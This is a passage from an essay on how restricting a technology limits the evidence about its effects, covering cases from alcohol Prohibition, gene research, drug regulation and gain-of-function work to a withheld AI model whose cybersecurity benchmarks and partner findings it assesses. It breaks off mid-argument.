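In Germany, researchers at least knew how much electricity every plant produced, but a ban can also stop records from being kept of the activity it forbids. The United States banned the production, sale and transport of alcohol from 1920 to 1933. Until then, tax records had shown roughly how much Americans drank, but they did not cover bootleggers' sales during the ban.

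Miron and Zwiebel, in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, estimated drinking from deaths, mental hospital records and crime statistics. These proxies suggest that consumption fell to about 30% of its earlier level when Prohibition began, then rose to 60–70% over the next several years. It stayed about the same immediately after repeal and took roughly another decade to return to its earlier level.

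Prohibition may have changed the proxies for drinking in ways unrelated to how much people drank. Arrests for drunkenness depend on how strict the police are, and police may become stricter when alcohol is illegal. Poisonous bootleg liquor may raise deaths from alcoholism even if people drink less. Deaths from cirrhosis, a liver disease that heavy drinking causes, are harder to distort in this way. But they are a poor measure of moderate drinking, and the disease can take many years to kill.

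Even the cirrhosis figures are easy to misread. Dills and Miron (*Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, 2003) found an average of 7.3 cirrhosis deaths a year per 100,000 people during Prohibition, compared with 11.5 over the rest of the twentieth century up to 1997. Earlier writers compared years such as 1915 and 1925 and credited Prohibition with halving the death rate. But the rate had been falling since 1908 and had almost reached its low point by 1919, the year before the national ban began.

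Many states had already passed their own prohibition laws, so Dills and Miron compared states to check whether those laws explained the early decline. The steepest declines came in states that still allowed alcohol, including New York and Pennsylvania. The war, the 1918 influenza epidemic, a collapse in immigration, and wartime limits on brewing and distilling may all have contributed, but the data are not enough to separate their effects.

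After allowing for this earlier decline, Dills and Miron estimate that national Prohibition reduced cirrhosis deaths by 10 to 20%. Their individual estimates range from an increase of about 21% to a decrease of about 31%, depending on how they measure enforcement and taxes and which years they include. In an earlier paper, *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, Miron found that Prohibition had a modest effect on drinking and may even have increased it.

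These results are less contradictory than they look. Dills and Miron estimate that a 1% fall in drinking reduces cirrhosis deaths by only 0.4 to 0.7%. A 10 to 20% fall in cirrhosis would then match a fall in drinking of about 14% to more than 40%, which includes the 30–40% that Miron and Zwiebel found for the later years of Prohibition. Americans probably drank less because of Prohibition, but how much less is still unclear after decades of research.

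Measurement also remained poor after the ban ended. Official figures show that Americans in 1934, the first year after repeal, drank only 37% as much as at the pre-Prohibition peak, far below the 60–70% that the proxies suggest. The official figures count legal sales, and many drinkers were presumably still buying from bootleggers they knew.

### Effects that cross borders or take decades

Repeal produced better evidence than Prohibition had, because it happened unevenly. States could stay dry, and many let counties or towns decide by vote. By 1935, alcohol was legal in some form in 2,120 counties and illegal in 991.

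Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka (2017), in *Infant Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition*, used this patchwork to study whether legal alcohol harmed babies. In the 1930s few people knew that drinking during pregnancy was dangerous. The researchers grouped nearby counties in threes. One county in each group allowed alcohol, one banned it but bordered a county that allowed it, and one was dry and had only dry neighbours. Compared with the dry counties that had only dry neighbours, infant deaths rose by 4.0% in the wet counties and by 4.7% in the dry counties next to a wet one, where residents could drive across the county line to buy a drink.

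If the researchers had compared each wet county only with the dry county next door, they would have found no harm, since the difference between 4.0% and 4.7% is small enough to be chance. They estimate that repeal may have caused almost 27,000 infant deaths between 1934 and 1939. A comparison over time would have been even more misleading. Repeal might have seemed to help, because infant deaths fell by 16% nationwide in those years for other reasons.

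That estimate is less certain than its precise percentages make it seem. Nobody recorded how much mothers in each county drank, so the claim that legal sales affected infant deaths through drinking is an inference. Counties also chose whether to allow alcohol, and those that allowed it may have been changing in other ways. Still, it's hard to think of another reason babies would die more often in dry counties that bordered wet ones.

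A ban can look less or more effective than it is, depending on whether buyers or producers cross the border. If people in a restricted area buy from next door, researchers who compare the two areas will underestimate what a wider ban would achieve. If producers move next door, researchers will overestimate it, because the ban has relocated some of the harm instead of preventing it. Germany's extra electricity imports pose this problem, since power plants in neighbouring countries may have polluted more.

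Other effects take decades to appear. *Later-Life Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition* (Jacks, Pendakur and colleagues, 2023) tracked deaths between 1990 and 2004 among Americans born from 1930 to 1941. Those whose home state had allowed alcohol before they were born had a death rate 3.3% higher than those from dry states. Deaths from heart disease and stroke increased, while deaths in motor accidents, which alcohol before birth should not affect, did not. People who were already a few years old when their state legalized alcohol showed no similar increase.

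The study's main comparison group is only three states, Kansas, Mississippi and Oklahoma, which stayed dry throughout the period and could easily differ from the rest in some other way that matters. But if the finding is right, even a very careful evaluation of repeal in 1940 would have missed a harm that became measurable fifty years later. A one-season trial of eggplant would also miss harms that take decades to appear.

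### Places that choose their own rules

Places usually restrict an activity because of something about their people or history that may also affect the outcome. American states that banned alcohol before 1920 were mostly rural and already had few cirrhosis deaths, so a naive comparison would make their laws look more effective than they were. The opposite error is possible when a place restricts something because it has a serious problem, since the restriction may then appear to have caused the harm.

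Comparing changes instead of levels removes some of this bias, and comparing close neighbours removes some more. Delays can also help. After repeal, some states that wanted legal alcohol had to wait until their legislatures replaced older laws. Jacks and his co-authors argue that the exact year in which a state legalized alcohol was therefore partly accidental. Two states with the same attitude to drink could have different alcohol laws for a year or two, and comparing them over that time is the closest this episode comes to an experiment.

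These comparisons are impossible if every place adopts the same rule. Almost every country has phased out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, so researchers have no comparison country to show what continued use would have done. They can still estimate the effects by studying the chemistry in a laboratory and modelling the atmosphere. Such estimates are much less reliable when the missing information is about people's behaviour, as it is for snus and alcohol. If Sweden had accepted the EU ban on snus in 1995, Europeans would know far less about what happens when smokers have a legal alternative.

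Researchers could still compare the world before and after a universal ban, but only if the public had used the technology before the ban. They could not do this for a new AI model that its developer withholds, because the public has never used it.

Waiting for another country to try a technology first also raises a question of fairness. Bangladesh's farmers bore whatever risks the crop had, and India could use the resulting evidence without sharing those risks. This seems acceptable when any harm stays within the country that agreed to the trial. It seems much less acceptable for an engineered virus or anything else that spreads, because other countries would be exposed to the risk without having agreed to it.

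### Whether the evidence changed anyone's mind

The Bangladeshi results have had little visible effect in India. In July 2024 the Supreme Court of India (2024) ordered the government to draw up a national policy on modified crops. Regulators had cleared a modified mustard for seed production and testing in October 2022, but it went back on hold, according to SpicyIP's *Keeping Up with The (GM) Crops* (2025). By December 2026, cotton was still the only modified crop that Indian farmers could legally grow commercially.

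A panel of Indian ministers began to reconsider genetically modified food crops in February 2026. *India a complex market for GM crops with Govt indecisive, say analysts* (2026) quotes the research agency BMI, which thinks the cost of poultry feed pushed the government to do so. In November the minister Piyush Goyal said India would never allow imports of genetically modified products (Business Standard, *India will never allow imports of genetically modified products*, 2026), though the country already imports oil from modified soybeans and canola.

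Many Indian farmers plant genetically modified crops without waiting for approval. Some grow Bt eggplant illegally (Genetic Literacy Project, *Pro-GMO Indian farmers defy government restrictions, plant unapproved insect resistant Bt eggplant*, 2022). *25% of cotton acres in India now grows illegal seed* (Jha, 2026) reports a field survey, with laboratory tests, that found unapproved herbicide-tolerant cotton on 24 to 30% of the country's cotton land in 2025–26. Two seed industry associations supported the survey, and they have an interest in showing how much trade they lose. The numbers are good evidence that farmers want the crop, but poor evidence of how well it would perform if it were legal, because nobody checks what is in the seed bags.

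The European Commission has been no more receptive to the Swedish figures. Brussels Signal (2025) reported in October that lung cancer in Sweden was 61% below the EU average, and that the Commission seemed unimpressed while it worked on new tobacco rules. The German estimates did not stop the phase-out either. Germany kept its last three reactors open for a few extra months because of the gas shortage that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine, then closed them in April 2023. Their owners have since been dismantling them, so Germany could no longer bring them back cheaply in response to new evidence about air pollution.

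National Prohibition did end, but mostly for other reasons. Worry about crime and federal power grew during the 1920s, and the Depression left governments in desperate need of alcohol taxes, which had supplied 15% of government revenue before 1920. The careful comparisons came much too late to influence repeal. Dills and Miron published theirs seventy years afterward, and the study of infant deaths appeared fourteen years after that. The delay was eight years for the German closures and nine for the Indian moratorium.

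Lateness is only part of the explanation, since the Indian and European bans are still in force and their governments could act on the evidence now. The evidence also tends to cover only part of what people are arguing about. Someone who opposes Bt eggplant because it might contaminate native varieties, or because she distrusts seed companies, has little reason to change her mind because yields rose. A health official who believes snus would attract teenagers can accept the Swedish death rates and still support the ban.

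The comparison of air fares that helped end federal control of American airlines was more persuasive, perhaps because any passenger could understand the prices.

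## Experiments and trials permitted under a restriction

A government can ban general use of a product but still let researchers experiment with it, so that people can keep learning whether the ban is needed without waiting for another country to try the product. Bans have varied widely in how much research they allow, and in a few cases people fear the experiment itself.

### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different sources, often different species. They usually put it into a bacterium, which copies the DNA every time it divides. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join bacterial DNA to DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. He planned to put the result into *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist telephoned to object, and Berg postponed that step.

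In July 1974 a committee led by Berg asked scientists worldwide to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to DNA that could copy itself inside a cell. The moratorium was voluntary, but *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) reports that everyone observed it.

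The committee had no evidence that such experiments had harmed anybody. The best evidence on SV40 was reassuring, and it came from early polio vaccine, some batches of which had accidentally contained the virus. Scientists who met in 1973 saw no sign of a change in cancer among the several million people who had received the vaccine, though a firm answer would have needed a fuller search (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*).

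About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to decide what to do next. Donald Fredrickson, who became director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) later that year, thought that existing knowledge was hopelessly inadequate for their questions, and that the answers would have to come from the experiments they were considering forbidding. Keeping the moratorium until the work was proved safe would have prevented the experiments needed to prove it. They agreed instead that most of the work should resume under containment and that a few experiments should wait.

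Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* describes two forms of containment, physical and biological. The NIH guidelines of June 1976 set four levels of physical containment. The lowest, P1, was an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory. At the highest, P4, scientists worked through gloves fixed into airtight cabinets. Biological containment meant using organisms that would die if they escaped. Most researchers used K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that laboratories had grown since the 1920s. Riskier experiments required a weakened version that depended on nutrients rare in nature and could not tolerate sunlight or bile. The NIH approved a weakened strain only after seeing data on how poorly it survived, so the safeguard also produced some evidence.

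### What justified relaxing the rules

The guidelines hardly changed for two and a half years. Then a revision that took effect in January 1979 lowered the containment levels for most experiments and exempted those that seemed safest.

Much of the evidence behind this revision concerned K-12. In June 1977 experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that K-12 is harmless and that adding foreign DNA cannot make it cause disease. Specialists in infection had known some of this for years. At Asilomar two British researchers had already presented experiments suggesting that K-12 was unlikely to pass its plasmids, small loops of DNA, to other gut bacteria. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Fredrickson regretted that the molecular biologists had not consulted more such specialists before writing the rules. The evidence came from another field, and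 no ban had hidden it.

The contained work supplied more. By about 1978 researchers had carried out over 250 studies with recombinant DNA and had seen no harm to people or the environment. Where they tested the modified organisms, these competed poorly with unmodified ones. The clean record was encouraging but statistically weak. Suppose that every study carries the same independent risk of an accident that people would notice. If that risk were 1.2%, the chance of 250 studies without an accident would be

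(1 − 0.012)^250 ≈ 0.05

So the record was good evidence that the risk was no higher than about 1.2% per study, but a 1.2% risk would still have been alarming for a technique that thousands of laboratories wanted to use.

Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin at the NIH ran a more direct test. In a high-security laboratory, they put DNA from polyoma, a virus that infects mice, into K-12 and gave the live bacteria to mice by mouth and by injection. The mice did not become infected. The experiment was designed to measure the disputed danger, but opponents went to court in May 1977 to block it, and the government did not win the case until March 1978. Rowe and Martin published their results in 1979, after the first relaxation took effect. Talbot says NIH risk experiments provided part of the scientific support for the changes made over the years.

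The evidence for relaxing the rules came partly from work done under containment and partly from earlier knowledge of a familiar bacterium. Worry about losing the new biotechnology industry to other countries also influenced the American and British governments as they loosened their rules. A more cautious official could have read the same evidence differently.

Later experience supports the decision more strongly than the evidence available in 1978 could. In January 1980 the NIH lowered the physical containment requirements for many experiments with K-12, which about 80% of all studies used, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). By 1995 scientists had done millions of recombinant DNA experiments with no documented hazard to public health, and most of the work was unregulated. By the same calculation, a million independent experiments without an accident would rule out a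 risk above about three in a million per experiment.

Fredrickson thought that a fair judgment of Asilomar should depend on whether the decision was justified at the time, not on this later record or the benefits the technique has brought. The decision probably was justified. The slow revision of the guidelines is harder to defend. By his own account, they clearly needed changing within six months, but they contained no procedure for doing so. The 1979 version let anyone propose an amendment, and the NIH then amended the rules about every three months.

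### Thalidomide and the trials that taught little

The rule for medicines is stricter, because a company may not sell a new drug until trials have shown that it works and is acceptably safe. Wildavsky's objection to demanding proof of safety in advance is weaker here, because the law lets companies gather that proof by testing the drug on volunteers.

That arrangement was much looser in the United States before 1962, when companies could give unapproved drugs to doctors for research with almost no supervision. Thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe deformities in thousands of babies in Europe and elsewhere whose mothers had taken it early in pregnancy. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the Food and Drug Administration, kept it off the American market because she thought the testing inadequate. According to Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, 1,200 American doctors still received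 over 2.5 million thalidomide tablets and gave them to about 20,000 patients, of whom 624 were reported as pregnant. Ten deformed babies were born to women who had taken these tablets in the first three months of pregnancy.

The doctors did not have to tell their patients that the drug was experimental. Much of this supposed research was so casual that it exposed people to the danger while producing little evidence. An exemption for research is useful only if somebody keeps proper records and compares the results with something.

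In 1962, Congress began requiring companies to get permission for human tests and to show through controlled studies that a drug was effective as well as safe. The paperwork grew. The manufacturer Parke-Davis submitted 27 pages for a drug in 1938 and slightly more than 72,000 for an anaesthetic in 1968.

### Counting the drugs that never arrived

Journalists can find the victims of a bad drug that the regulator approved, but when it delays a good drug, patients die of the disease they already had, and their families may never learn that a treatment existed abroad or could have existed. Alexander Schmidt, who headed the agency in the 1970s, said that congressional hearings criticizing an approval were too frequent to count, but that he could not find one in the agency's whole history into a failure to approve a new drug. Officials noticed that they got into trouble for approving bad drugs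 and not for delaying good ones. Agency staff told Seidman that one colleague who distrusted anything the companies said had been able to hold up heart drugs, and that none were approved between 1968 and 1972.

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the hidden loss. He started by counting drugs with a chemical formula that nobody had sold before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 of these drugs a year in the United States from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

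A simple before-and-after comparison might mislead, so Peltzman estimated how many drugs companies would have introduced without the new law. Using figures for 1948 to 1962, he related the number of new drugs to the size of the prescription market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already introduced. Applying the same relationship to the years after 1962, he predicted about 41 new drugs a year, some 25 more than actually appeared, and attributed the entire gap to the law. He also made a rough check against Britain. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many from 1966 to 1971.

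Having fewer drugs would have been no loss if the missing ones were useless. Peltzman reasoned that doctors would gradually stop prescribing a drug that did not work, so if useless drugs had been common before 1962, demand for new drugs should have fallen sharply in the years after their launch. It had hardly fallen. He concluded that the law had prevented little waste and kept many useful drugs off the market, and that its net effect on patients was like a 5 to 10% tax on their spending on medicines. According to Seidman, Peltzman estimated that the law saved about $100 million a year on ineffective drugs, but cost $300–400 million a year through fewer drugs and less information and another $50 million through weaker competition.

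The main criticism is that Peltzman judged a drug's worth by how much of it people bought. Doctors choose drugs but don't pay for or take them, rely heavily on manufacturers for information, and often cannot tell from their own patients whether a drug has worked. At a Senate hearing in 1973, Peltzman argued that a drug that was a real advance should sell more than the average drug. Senator Gaylord Nelson then cited a drug that doctors prescribed often although most experts thought they should almost never use it. Peltzman's argument is partly reasonable, but useless drugs can also sell well.

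Peltzman did check his result against expert opinion, and part of that check favours the law more than he allowed. Using American Medical Association evaluations, he made a deliberately long list of new drugs that might be ineffective or no better than a cheaper one. The list included 16 of the 80 drugs evaluated from 1960–62 and 9 of the 94 from 1964–70, so the proportion fell by about half. He discounted the difference because one like it would occur by chance about 7% of the time. His stronger argument was that the money wasted on the doubtful drugs was small compared with the benefit from the others.

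The regulator made a different objection, that only important new drugs matter and that their number had stayed about the same for 22 years. Peltzman replied that deciding which drugs are important is highly subjective, and that an unpublished version of the same list showed a significant change. His forecast is also uncertain, because it is based on 15 years of data and the number of new drugs had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. The 1973 paper leaves out drug safety, even though fears about safety had led Congress to act.

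The pharmacologist William Wardell avoided some of these problems by looking at particular drugs that Britain had and America lacked. He concluded that the United States had lost more than it gained by its caution. One drug that critics of the American delay mentioned was practolol, a heart drug that some patients with asthma could take when they could not tolerate the American alternative. By 1975 British doctors had linked practolol to severe damage to the eyes and to the lining of the abdomen, and its maker withdrew it from general use. The delay that in 1973 had seemed to deny Americans a useful drug now seemed to have protected them from a harmful one. This does not refute Wardell's case for the other drugs, but it does show that it is unsafe to estimate the harm done by a delay before a drug's effects are well understood in the country that adopted it first.

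The regulator's defence was nearly true by definition, a flaw that also appears in the law on illegal drugs. Its officials told the Senate that Americans lacked no important drug known to be safe and effective. But as Seidman pointed out, the agency considered a drug's safety and effectiveness known only if the evidence would have justified approving it.

### Drugs with no accepted medical use

The United States put LSD, psilocybin (the active ingredient of magic mushrooms) and cannabis in Schedule I of its Controlled Substances Act of 1970, and added MDMA (ecstasy) in the 1980s. Schedule I, the strictest category, is for drugs with a high potential for abuse, no currently accepted medical use and no accepted safety under medical supervision. A 1971 United Nations convention requires similar controls on psychedelics. Neither law forbids research, but researchers need special licences and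 secure storage, and have to find a manufacturer willing to supply the drug.

David Nutt, Leslie King and David Nichols argued in *Effects of Schedule I drug laws on neuroscience research and treatment innovation* (2013) that Schedule I controls make research difficult and in many cases almost impossible. A drug leaves the strictest schedule when it has an accepted medical use, but acceptance depends on clinical trials, which the schedule makes slow and expensive. Years without trials then leave the drug without an accepted use, which seems to confirm that it belongs in that schedule. The difficulty of obtaining a drug for research also does not match how dangerous it is. British hospitals can keep heroin, which doctors there prescribe for severe pain, more easily than psilocybin.

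Psychiatrists gave LSD to thousands of patients in the 1950s and 1960s, but human research on psychedelics then almost disappeared for a generation. Scheduling was only one cause. The 1962 law already required controlled trials, which few LSD researchers had run, and the drug's manufacturer stopped supplying it in 1965. The early results were also less impressive than enthusiasts remember, because most studies had no proper comparison group. Still, other psychiatric drugs survived the requirement for better trials, and LSD researchers could have met it more easily without the extra restrictions that came with scheduling.

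For about fifty years, a single farm at the University of Mississippi grew all the cannabis that American researchers could legally give to volunteers. Meanwhile, most states legalized the drug for medical use, and millions of people bought products much stronger than the farm's. Researchers could not test those dispensary products in trials. As a result, cannabis was in mass use without good trials, which is nearly the reverse of what drug law is meant to produce.

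Several of these obstacles have since eased. The American government licensed more growers from 2021, and Congress simplified registration for cannabis researchers in 2022 and for many other Schedule I researchers in 2025. The UN drugs commission voted in 2020 to take cannabis off the list of especially dangerous drugs with little medical value. In 2023 the US health department also changed how it judged whether cannabis had an accepted medical use. The old test required adequate, well-controlled studies proving that the drug worked, which the restriction had made harder to run. The department asked instead whether many licensed practitioners were already using cannabis under state law, and whether that use had some credible scientific support. It found that more than 30,000 practitioners had authority to recommend the drug, and advised moving it to Schedule III. In December 2025 President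 Trump ordered officials to finish the move quickly.

This solution was available only because the states had defied the federal ban. Psilocybin and MDMA had no comparable network of prescribers and were still in Schedule I at the start of 2026. Australia has let authorized psychiatrists prescribe both for a few conditions since July 2023.

Results have been mixed since research became easier. Two late-stage trials found that MDMA with psychotherapy helped people with post-traumatic stress disorder, but American regulators declined to approve it in August 2024. One problem was that nearly all the participants who took MDMA could tell that they had. Another was that about two in five had used it before, so they may have been unusually likely to expect and enjoy its effects. In 2025 a trial of a single dose of psilocybin for severe depression found a real but modest benefit over placebo, averaging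 3.6 points on a 60-point scale. Nutt and his colleagues were right that the law had kept people ignorant, but this does not mean that it had denied them a cure.

### When the experiment is the danger

Researchers working with recombinant DNA could use a harmless strain and weaken it further. This is much harder in gain-of-function research on pathogens, where scientists give a virus or bacterium new abilities, sometimes making it spread more easily or cause worse disease. Experiments on a weakened virus cannot fully show whether a virus can gain the ability to spread.

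In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each made versions of H5N1 bird flu that passed through the air between ferrets. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from one person to another. The experiments showed that a few mutations could let a bird flu virus spread through the air among mammals. Supporters said this finding would help officials recognize dangerous strains in nature, but opponents said the laboratories had created such strains themselves.

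In October 2014, the US government stopped new funding for work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible through the air in mammals. The decision followed a series of accidents with other germs at federal laboratories. The government also asked researchers who already had such funding to pause voluntarily, and later exempted some projects. The pause lasted until December 2017, when the health department introduced a special review for the riskiest proposals.

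The government used the time to commission a risk assessment of more than a thousand pages from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. The consultants found so little data on how often laboratory workers make mistakes that they had to borrow error rates from other industries. Scientists' own estimates of the risk differed by a factor of more than three million. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the physician Thomas Inglesby put the chance of starting a pandemic at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 for each year that one laboratory did such work. Fouchier calculated that his own laboratory would start one less than once in 33 billion years.

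A safe record could not settle this for a very long time. Ten laboratories working for ten years would have about a 90% chance of causing no pandemic even if the higher risk estimate were correct, and almost a 100% chance if Fouchier were right. A pause itself provides no evidence either way. A systematic record of small accidents, such as torn gloves, leaks and infected workers, would help, because these are common enough to count and are the first steps towards a large accident. Laboratories could collect that record while working on ordinary pathogens, so people could still learn about the risks of the most dangerous work while it is paused.

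On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered a stricter policy on dangerous gain-of-function research, one day before rules written under his predecessor were due to take effect. His order ended federal funding for this research in countries such as China and Iran, and suspended funding elsewhere until officials had written a replacement policy. They missed the 120-day deadline. The order covers more kinds of pathogen than the 2014 pause did, and defines the research so broadly that scientists have had trouble telling which projects it includes. Cautious universities may therefore stop harmless work too, losing the evidence it would have produced.

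The loss of evidence is a weak objection to banning the few experiments that could start a pandemic, because they put everyone at risk without consent and the harm would be permanent. It is a stronger objection to banning the much larger body of related work, including studies of a single viral protein or of mutations that weaken a virus.

### What small trials miss

A controlled trial is the best way to find out what a treatment does directly to people who agree to take it, but it is far less useful for detecting rare harms. In 1998 American regulators approved a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in babies. In the trials, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants had developed a dangerous bowel obstruction, compared with 1 of 4,633 infants who did not get the vaccine, a difference that could easily have been chance. After doctors had vaccinated hundreds of thousands of babies,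 it became clear that the vaccine caused about one extra case per 10,000 babies vaccinated, and the maker withdrew it in 1999.

The makers of the next two rotavirus vaccines each ran a trial with more than 60,000 infants to look for the same harm. The first of these vaccines reached American babies in 2006. In the meantime, rotavirus was killing several hundred thousand children a year, nearly all in poor countries, where even a vaccine with that side effect would have prevented far more deaths than it caused. The deaths from rotavirus did not lead to any withdrawal or inquiry.

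Some effects of a product appear only when many people use it. A trial can show that an antibiotic cures an infection, but resistance becomes a public problem only after years of heavy use, much as borers may eventually become resistant to Bt eggplant. A trial of one driverless car cannot show what happens to traffic when half the cars in a city are driverless and people have moved further from work because they no longer mind the journey. Researchers can observe more of these effects by running a trial on a whole town instead of scattered individuals, but a town is too small to change what manufacturers build or what criminals learn to do.

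Misuse is even harder to study, because volunteers in a trial mostly follow instructions. American regulators approved the painkiller OxyContin, a slow-release opioid tablet, in 1995, and its main trial lasted two weeks. After it came into wide use, people discovered that crushing the tablet released the whole dose at once. Patients in a supervised trial had little reason to try that, whereas testers of AI models are often paid to look for ways to misuse them.

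## Testing AI models that are withheld from the public

A withheld model is one that its developer has built but does not offer to the public. The developer can run it thousands of times and let chosen outsiders try it. Drug companies also test their products before sale, but they must show a regulator the results. The developer of a withheld model mostly decides who tests it, for how long, and how much others can read about the results.

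The best-documented case is Claude Mythos Preview. The American company Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and said at the same time that it would not let the public use it.

### Why Anthropic held the model back

During testing, Mythos Preview found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and worked out how an attacker could use them. This ability can help companies repair their software, but it can also help criminals break in. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model and its tests, gives this as the main reason for withholding the model from the public. Anthropic offered it to organizations that maintain important software, on condition that they used it only for cybersecurity. According to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, more than 40 organizations got access. Eleven of them, including Apple, Google,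 Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, joined an initiative called Project Glasswing. Anthropic provided up to $100 million in credits to pay for their use of the model.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) sets out Anthropic's reasoning for restricting the model. When automated tools for finding software flaws first spread, people worried that they would help attackers. They did, but defenders now depend on the same tools. Carlini and his colleagues expected language models to follow a similar course, with a dangerous period at the start. They hoped that defenders who got the model first could repair the most important systems before similar models became common.

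This is an argument for delay, and it assumes the delay will be short. Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that runs such tests, told Axios that other companies would have comparable models in six to 18 months.

It is hard to say what Anthropic would have done if it had not restricted access to the model. Its published policy for handling dangerous models did not require it to withhold this one. The company thought the risk of catastrophe was low, and that the risk from new kinds of biological weapon would stay low even if everyone could use the model. Graham said that Anthropic had never formally planned to make this version generally available. The alternative might therefore have been a public release in April, a later release with better safeguards, or unannounced use inside the company. Restricted access looks cautious compared with an April release, but fairly open compared with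 unannounced internal use.

OpenAI faced a similar problem but released its model, GPT-6 Astra, to the public in September 2026, although it was the company's first to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability on its own scale. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that the company had greatly strengthened its protections against harmful use. The two decisions are not directly comparable, because defenders had five more months to prepare before OpenAI's release.

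### Tests in artificial settings

Most of the evidence about Mythos Preview comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. Some were too easy to show how good the model was. On each of ten attempts, it solved all 35 challenges that Anthropic used from one public benchmark. On a harder benchmark, which asks a model to reproduce known flaws in real software from a description, it scored 83%, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best public model at the time.

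Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview turned known flaws in an old version of the Firefox browser into working attacks 181 times, whereas Opus 4.6 had done so only twice in several hundred attempts. Almost all of the 181 successes used the same two flaws, which Mozilla had already fixed, and the test environment lacked some of a real browser's defences. When Anthropic removed those two flaws from the test, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models.

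The British government does its own testing through the AI Security Institute. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture and would take a human an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview captured it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

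Nobody was defending the simulated network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. A real company may have staff watching for intruders, and an attacker who sets off an alarm may lose access. The institute therefore would not say whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system.

Tests can also make a model look weaker than it is. The institute initially reported that Mythos Preview could not complete a second simulation, of industrial equipment. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that the institute later tested the version Anthropic's partners had received, which completed that simulation in 3 of 10 attempts. Some people had concluded from tests of an earlier version that the model was hardly better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The institute also found that the model's results kept improving with more computing, up to the limit of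 the test, so an attacker with more money might get better results than the testers did.

Testing a model in a simulation without defenders probably exaggerates what it could do to a bank, while testing an early version or using a limited budget understates it. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI, combined about 15 benchmarks into one index. Most of the benchmarks measure exploit development, the ability to turn a known flaw into a working attack. It fitted a straight line to the scores of models since early 2025 and found that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that line, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months.

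Measuring a model's lead in months helps in judging a delay. If progress had returned to the earlier trend, models would have reached the level of Mythos Preview around November 2026, or between July 2026 and May 2027 if the interval is right. Graham's forecast of six to 18 months covers October 2026 to October 2027, so the two estimates are broadly consistent. Both suggest that Anthropic could expect to give defenders several months, perhaps a year, but not much longer. However, the trend line includes only published scores, so it would miss any progress that rivals kept private. Developers also reported many of the scores themselves.

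### What the defenders found

The second kind of evidence comes from real software. Epoch AI counted the serious security flaws that 21 notable organizations recorded publicly. The total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. Both figures were likely to rise further, because a flaw can take weeks to appear in the public record.

Some partners were enthusiastic. Mozilla thought the model was as good as elite security researchers, though it found no new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said advanced models including Mythos Preview had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks.

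The increase coincided with both the arrival of the model and a large amount of free computing. Anthropic provided credits, and OpenAI was supporting similar work. If the same organizations had received the same amount to spend on Opus 4.6, they would surely also have found more flaws than in 2025. Epoch AI could not tell how much of the increase came from the better model and how much from the extra spending.

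Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was much better than the AI tools the developers were already using. But curl is among the most thoroughly checked programs in the world, and those earlier tools had presumably caught most of the flaws that were easy to find. The result does not show how the model would do on the neglected software of a small hospital.

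A fairer comparison would run the old and new models on the same code with the same budget. The restriction did not prevent this, since partners could also use the older public model. Carlini and colleagues did something close to it on about a thousand open-source projects, running each model once from each of roughly 7,000 starting points. The older models each caused about 250 to 275 crashes of the two mildest kinds, and Mythos Preview caused 595. It also took complete control of ten programs, while the older models took control of none. This is good evidence of a real advance, though the test measures how well models exploit bugs as well as how well they find them, and the same number of runs may have cost more for one model than for another.

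Epoch AI concluded that the model was clearly much better at exploit development, but that its advantage in finding flaws on a fixed budget was uncertain. The model also raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious. These advantages may matter more than they seem to, because people still have to check each report before anyone fixes the flaw.

Finding a flaw protects people only once someone repairs it. By April, the software's maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the possible flaws that Anthropic had found. A rise in recorded vulnerabilities shows that the programme was giving defenders work to do, but it is little evidence of whether attackers were succeeding less often.

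### From capability to harm

None of these tests measures how much harm a public release would have done. Suppose that 10 million people could use a model and that one in 100,000 of them, or 100 people, would attack somebody with it. If 10% of them would succeed without the model and 40% with it, the model would raise the number of successful attacks from 10 to 40.

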